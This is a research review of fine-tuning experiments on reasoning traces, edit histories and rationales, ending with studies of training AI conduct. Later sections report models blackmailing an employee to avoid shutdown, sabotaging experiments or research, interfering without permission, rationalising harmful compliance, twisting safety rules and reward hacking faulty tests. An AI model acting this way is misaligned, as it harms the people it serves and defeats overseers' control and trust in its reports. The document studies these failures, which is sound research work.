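Students trained on a well-chosen half of the data did better than students trained on all of it. The two halves cover different problems, which could explain some of the difference between them. Long traces weren't the cause, because removing the longest ones lowered accuracy every time. The students seem to have benefited from traces that worked on a problem at length and suffered from those that changed approach often.

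Student models also fitted R1's traces much more closely than gpt-oss's, with training loss settling at 0.2 to 0.3 for R1 and around 0.6 for gpt-oss. But the students trained on R1's traces did worse on new problems, so a developer can't choose between teachers by checking whose traces a student learns to predict most easily.

### From a toy game to science questions

The student models in the filtering experiment all learned from traces with some exploration. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, also tested training without it. They fine-tuned base models on 20,480 mathematics problems with responses by Qwen3-32B, each containing a reasoning trace and a polished solution. They trained other copies on the same problems with only the polished solutions, and others on 20,000 Countdown games with reasoning traces by Qwen3-32B.

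| Training text | MATH500, Qwen3-14B | MATH500, Qwen3-8B | MATH500, InternLM2.5-20B | GPQA, Qwen3-14B | GPQA, Qwen3-8B | GPQA, InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 76.8% | 53.7% | 44.1% | 39.7% | 20.9% |
| Polished mathematics solutions | 82.4% | 77.4% | 57.9% | 48.3% | 45.1% | 35.7% |
| Mathematics traces and solutions | 95.1% | 90.1% | 80.3% | 63.3% | 48.5% | 41.4% |
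| Countdown traces | 91.5% | 87.6% | 54.5% | 53.0% | 41.6% | 25.3% |

Adding traces to the same polished solutions raised every score in the table. For the two Qwen3 students, training on traces from Countdown, a simple number game, improved competition mathematics scores more than training on polished solutions to real mathematics problems. On AIME24, Qwen3-14B scored 14.7% before training, 17.0% after training on the polished solutions and 41.7% after training on Countdown traces. Countdown involves almost no mathematical knowledge beyond arithmetic, so Ren and colleagues attribute the gain to procedures such as breaking up a problem, checking and backtracking.

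InternLM2.5-20B gained less than a point on MATH500 from training on Countdown. It is larger than the Qwen3 students but started with weaker reasoning, and Ren and colleagues suggest that a student needs to know enough about a subject to apply the procedures to it. The Qwen3 students also belong to the same family as the teacher, which may have made the teacher's traces easier for them to use.

Evidence that weaker students copy the wordiness of traces comes from the mathematics data. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on the same traces. The largest improved across many subjects, and its responses got much longer at first, then shorter again. The smallest improved little or got worse, even at mathematics, and its responses stayed long. The students all came from one model family, so a mismatch with the teacher is less likely to explain the difference.

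Early in training, strong student models also wrote long responses that kept returning to unproductive approaches, and their accuracy fell on several tests outside mathematics. With more training, accuracy recovered and passed its original level, and correct responses included more checking. Stopping after one pass through the data would have made traces look much less useful than they did after eight. Repeating examples also helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of training steps and examples per step, Qwen3-14B scored 61.7% on AIME24 after eight passes through 2,500 examples and 48.0% after one pass through 20,000.

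Polished solutions were better training data for following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether responses meet stated requirements, Qwen3-14B scored 71.7% after training on polished solutions, 68.9% after traces and solutions, and 61.3% after Countdown. Training on traces also made all three students in the table more likely to comply with harmful requests, while polished solutions had a much smaller effect. The models trained on traces often complied after generating a justification, such as that the information was "for educational purposes". The habit of looking for another way around an obstacle, which can help with hard problems, can also weaken refusals.

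### Drafts of encyclopedia articles

A revision history differs from a search trace because the writer may have been improving a text that already worked. Many edits add material or change the style without correcting an error.

In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on about five million Wikipedia edits. Given a passage and some reference documents, the model wrote a short plan, such as "add more information", and then the next version. The researchers left out edits that were later reverted, so the training data contained fewer rejected edits than Wikipedia's real edit history.

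PEER and WikiLM started from the same model and learned to write the same new versions of texts, but only PEER saw the earlier versions. Each then wrote 400 introductions to Wikipedia articles. On a measure of overlap with the real introductions, WikiLM scored 38.4 and PEER scored 37.7 when it made its own plans. PEER scored 39.4 when it followed three generic instructions from a person, "Create page" and then "Add more information" twice. On an automatic measure of faithfulness to the reference documents, PEER scored 40.6 with its own plans and WikiLM scored 38.7.

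Learning from drafts didn't make PEER's unaided text more like real articles, though it may have made the text more faithful. WikiLM was also trained more on writing whole passages. When an edit changed a single word, PEER learned only to make that change, but WikiLM still learned to write the entire passage.

*Learning to Model Editing Processes* (Reid and Neubig, 2022) tested whether a model predicts the next edit better when it is given several earlier drafts instead of only the latest one. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the real edit a higher probability. On Wikipedia, perplexity was 57.3 with one earlier version, 53.9 with two and 50.8 with three. On Python code, it fell from 34.2 to 29.5. Three human raters also found the edits more natural when the model had been given two versions, with an average rating of 3.2 out of 5 instead of 2.5.

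Some of this benefit came from vandalism. When an editor restores a vandalized article, the right text is often in an earlier version, so a model given that version has much less to guess. Reid and Neubig found a large improvement on such edits. This is good evidence that edit history helps a model predict edits, but Reid and Neubig didn't test whether it leads to better finished articles.

### Programs written one edit at a time

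Code makes it easier to test quality, because a computer can run the program. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024), in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis*, compared whole programs with made-up editing histories of the same programs. Their method, LintSeq, works backward from a finished program:

1. It deletes a random line.
2. It runs a linter, a tool that finds errors such as references to missing variables, and deletes any lines that no longer work.
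3. It repeats this until nothing is left, then reverses the sequence to get a series of additions.

For example, if a program adds up prices and prints the total, LintSeq might delete the print line first and then the calculation. Reversing these deletions gives an edit history that adds the calculation and then the print line. Each edit only inserts code that remains in the final program, so the history contains no mistakes or rejected drafts.

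The researchers took about 88,900 pairs of instructions and programs and made five edit sequences for each. They then fine-tuned matching models, some on the whole programs and others on the edit sequences, for the same number of steps. The table shows how often the two smallest models wrote a program that passed its tests on the first attempt.

| Model | HumanEval, whole programs | HumanEval, edits | MBPP, whole programs | MBPP, edits |
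|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters | 9.1% | 12.8% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| 400 million parameters | 11.3% | 13.4% | 15.5% | 19.4% |

The uncertainties are around two points, so no single gain is very reliable. But models with 2.6 to 14 billion parameters also improved by an average of 2.3 points on HumanEval and 4.3 on MBPP, with smaller gains on one of two harder benchmarks. The advantage grew when models could make several attempts, because the models trained on edits wrote more varied programs.

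The order of the edits mattered. When Piterbarg and colleagues deleted lines at random, without the linter, accuracy fell by 24 to 30% relative to LintSeq, although the number of edits was similar. Some of LintSeq's gain over training on whole programs may still come from having five versions of each program. The experiment shows that a record of construction can be useful even without failed attempts. It can't show whether real drafts are better. Also, a model trained only on these sequences never learns to delete a line.

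### Students' real drafts

Real drafts contain deletions and mistakes. In *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) collected such drafts from Pencil Code, a website where students learn to program. Each trace lists, in order, the versions of a program that a student ran. The traces come from more than a million students between 2015 and 2024.

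The researchers trained one model on full traces, another on final programs, and a third on synthetic traces that build up the final program by adding lines. Because full traces contain more text, the researchers also trained models on smaller sets of real and synthetic traces with the same number of unique tokens as the final programs. Each model received a student identifier and a title such as "snowman", then wrote programs for that combination.

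The main measure was BLEU, which counts the short sequences of words that a generated program shares with the student's real one. A score of 1 would mean a perfect match. For a 1-billion-parameter model with matched data, the scores were:

| Test | Final programs only | Full traces |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar student and title | 0.262 | 0.284 |
| New student, familiar title | 0.246 | 0.276 |
| Familiar student, new title | 0.042 | 0.059 |

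Training on full traces gave the higher score each time, even though the token limit meant the model saw fewer separate projects. Each gap is larger than the uncertainty in the individual scores, which is about 0.013 in the first two rows and 0.006 in the third. A smaller model with 124 million parameters scored about the same on familiar students and titles whether it was trained on traces or final programs, but its programs were more varied after training on traces.

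BLEU measures similarity to students' work, not correctness. If a student's final program has a bug, a model scores higher for reproducing the bug than for fixing it. This suits the researchers' goal of modeling how students program, but a developer can't use the scores to judge whether training on traces produces better code.

Ross and colleagues tested that question more directly by measuring error recovery. They gave the smaller models unfinished traces from new students, each stopping at a program that wouldn't run, and let the models continue. The model trained on real traces ended with a program that ran in 60 to 64% of cases, compared with 39 to 45% for the one trained on synthetic traces. To check whether the gap arose simply because the synthetic model couldn't delete anything, they trained another model on synthetic edits that could add or delete any lines. It reached only 40 to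 41%. They suggest that students' edits show which parts of a program tend to go wrong, unlike random edits, which treat every line alike.

This is consistent with the poor results from randomly planted errors and suggests that real mistakes can teach a model where to look. But a program that runs may still do the wrong thing, and the test didn't include the model trained on final programs. In one experiment, when the researchers replaced a student's identifier with a strong student's, the trace-trained model repaired more programs, but the results looked less like what the original student went on to write.

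## Do reasons matter when the lesson is conduct?

The experiments so far tested whether a model's answer was right or its program ran. Developers also fine-tune models on examples of good behavior, and the same good act can have different causes. A model might refuse a request because it recognizes the harm, or because the request looks like others it has learned to refuse. An example that shows only the refusal is consistent with either cause, much as the answer 408 is consistent with either long multiplication or the rounding trick. Rationales often make student models more accurate, but long reasoning traces also made Ren and colleagues' students more likely to comply with harmful requests, so we can't assume explanations improve conduct.

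### Training an agent not to blackmail

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic with Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. They put it in three fictional situations where it worked as an agent and could protect itself or its goal by unethical means. In one, the model reads company emails and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose. In the other two, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three situations.

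The researchers first had Claude write many similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well, but misconduct fell only to 15%.

They then added instructions to the prompt while generating the responses. The most effective version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, and object openly to unjust rules without breaking them. The researchers deleted these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts with good behavior. The new responses discussed ethics and values more, and training on them cut misconduct to about 3%.

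| Training text | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behavior with more ethical reasoning, 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same kind of text, 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | 19% |

The number of examples doesn't explain the differences between the sets of dilemmas, because results were similar when each set had exactly 8,000 transcripts.

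In the advice dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, the security architect of a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. The model declines to name a threshold, explains why the people responsible for the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. This conversation gives the model no incentive to protect itself. Yet the advice dataset worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas, which had 28 times as much text. The model trained on the advice dataset also scored best overall on misaligned behavior in a broader automated assessment.

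### More than the reasons changed

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action alone. Their results fit this conclusion but don't isolate the effect of teaching the reasons.

The model also gave its reasons in text that the user could read, rather than in a reasoning trace, because the researchers had switched off extended thinking. In that respect the responses were more like polished solutions, and the experiment provides little evidence about training on hidden reasoning.

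The plainer responses, written without the extra instructions, also gave reasons. In one printed example, a model that inspects damaged boats declines a chance to sabotage a rival system because doing so would compromise its integrity. A response written with the instructions, to a different dilemma, discusses the model's obligations at more length. It also proposes different actions, such as documenting the situation openly and raising concerns through proper channels. The student therefore saw better conduct as well as fuller explanations.

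The advice dataset has a similar problem. Its responses were first drafted under an instruction to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how the model should think and behave. Claude then reread each draft alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewrite, misconduct was 19%, barely below the original 22%. The drafts probably gave reasons too, since their writer had the same kind of instruction. If so, giving reasons isn't enough, and the rewrite must have improved the reasons, the advice or both.

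Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026) describes a similar method for Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on rewritten conversations improved results on all four safety tests. The researchers thought the critique and rewriting stage was the most important to get right, though they did not test each stage separately. They also found that examples that are reasonable individually can together teach a bad habit. After training on many examples of asking for clarification, an early version of the model asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

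Deleting the instructions could also have its own effect, because the student learns to respond to an ordinary prompt as if it had received the special instructions, whether or not the response contains reasons. Kutasov and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training. They state that this lowered misconduct further. Reasons in the response can't explain that further reduction, since the change was to the prompt.

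A direct test would remove only the explanations and keep the actions and the quality of advice the same. Kutasov and colleagues did not report such a test.

### The same cheese, two explanations

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) came closer by keeping the demonstrations fixed. A model spec is a document describing how a developer wants a model to behave. Midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and here it meant training on synthetic articles and other documents that discuss the spec.

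The researchers wrote two specs that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One attributed them to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other to a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations about cheese. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation. The second took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions.

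This is a cleaner test than Anthropic's because both students saw the same demonstrations, so differences in demonstration quality can't explain the results. But documents in favor of affordability might make a model favor affordability on their own. Li and colleagues therefore also tested models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations, and these showed the intended values less strongly.

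Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and measured how much the two kinds of training added to each other. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the intended value, the measure is

$$T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{cheese}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose a model favors the affordable option 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% after the cheese conversations, 50% after the documents and 70% after both. The separate gains add up to 15 points, but the combined gain is 30, so the measure is the difference, 15 points. A positive value means the explanation changed what the model learned from the demonstrations.

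Testing six models on two values gave 12 results. Six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five could have been due to chance. The Llama model showed the largest effect for the pro-America documents and no effect for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo showed the opposite. Each result came from a single training run, whereas Li and colleagues used four. So explanations can change what a model learns from identical examples, but the effect is small and unreliable at this scale.

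### Reasons and rules in the blackmail test

Li and colleagues also tested how midtraining affects misconduct. The test gave a model working as a company's email agent information that it might be replaced and a chance to leak secrets or endanger an employee. The spec explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
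|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The demonstrations already included the model's reasoning, so the documents must have added something the reasoning lacked. The documents also added 41 million tokens of text about good behavior. With up to 80,000 demonstrations, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct without the documents, so more examples can sometimes replace them.

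Another comparison separates the effect of reasons from that of extra detail. Li and colleagues wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third added more specific rules until it was as long as the second. All three used the same amount of training text. Both longer specs reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with the basic rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Since the extra rules also helped, some of the benefit of a longer spec comes from more precise instructions.

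Moral reasons can also lead a model to act against its instructions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulation in which a model objects to an experiment at an AI laboratory out of concern for another model's welfare. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20, but told the team each time. The researchers searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. But they do show why a training example that contains a well-argued ethical objection also has to show what the model may do about it.

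### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues tested how well a motive taught in documents survives later training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described dispatchers who maximize profit. They then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 8,192 assignments for which both motives lead to the same answer.

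When the motives later conflicted, the model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time. For another copy, the researchers changed 164 of the assignments, or 2%, to favor profit over the charter. That copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, although the documents contained 190 million tokens. It still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its values would have missed the change.

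These documents mostly taught rules and goals, and a fuller explanation of why the rules are good might have a more lasting effect. In a repeat of Li and colleagues' misconduct experiment, where the documents did explain the reasons, making 2% of the examples contrary raised Qwen2.5's misconduct from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, misconduct was 65%. Models trained on the documents misbehaved less at every share of contrary examples tested. But once a fifth of the examples were contrary, Qwen2.5's misconduct reached 67% even with the documents, as high as with instruction tuning alone.

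The charter model also had trouble with rules that appeared only in the documents it was trained on. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM on assignments that demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that wasn't trained on the charter documents. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with descriptions, so part of the gain came from the examples rather than the explanations.

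Results also differ on whether the effects survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues report that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, and that improvements from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Their training rewarded harmless behavior, which the documents also encouraged. Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that fitted both motives, and the documents then had little effect on a model that answered without reasoning first. When the model reasoned first, it often considered ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) also found that the effects tend to disappear during training for reasoning.

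Reinforcement learning alone can improve a model's conduct beyond the situations it was trained on. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behavior in areas outside the training data.

### Honest code, suspect reasoning

If good reasons can improve conduct beyond the actions shown, bad reasons might worsen it even when every action shown is good. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) tested this with reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. GPT-4o-mini had to write short programs and could see the tests for them, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by cheating, with code that returned the expected value for that specific input.

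The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. They sampled ten responses to each problem, kept only honest solutions and checked the data by hand, which left 146 examples. Then they deleted the instruction to cheat and trained GPT-4o-mini on the result. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than before training. When they left the instruction in, a copy trained on honest solutions cheated less.

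The reasoning that came before the code may explain this. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% identified one as wrong. In one example, the task is to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gives 20 as the answer for 10, 20 and 0. The trace discusses working around the faulty test before the model writes a correct function. The student learns from the whole response, so it is trained to produce the reasoning about the workaround as well as the honest code.

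Some cheating might have slipped through the filter. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that even a small fraction of cheating examples in fine-tuning data can teach a model to cheat. The manual check found two or three cheats that the automatic judge had missed, and the researchers removed them. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where they knew in advance which option was the cheat.

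Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher through patterns unrelated to the text's meaning. This works best when both started as the same model, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's responses. GPT-4o cheated more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before this training, cheated less. But every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

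The method closely resembles Anthropic's. In both studies, the researchers gave the writer an instruction, kept only the good outcomes and deleted the instruction before training. An instruction to care about ethics made the student behave better than the filtered actions alone would have, and an instruction to cheat made it behave worse. A developer who filters training data by outcome therefore also needs to check the writer's instructions.

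The experiment can't show that the reasoning passed on the trait, because the researchers did not train a copy on the code alone. If such a copy didn't cheat more, the reasoning would be the likely cause, and training on finished answers would be safer in this case.
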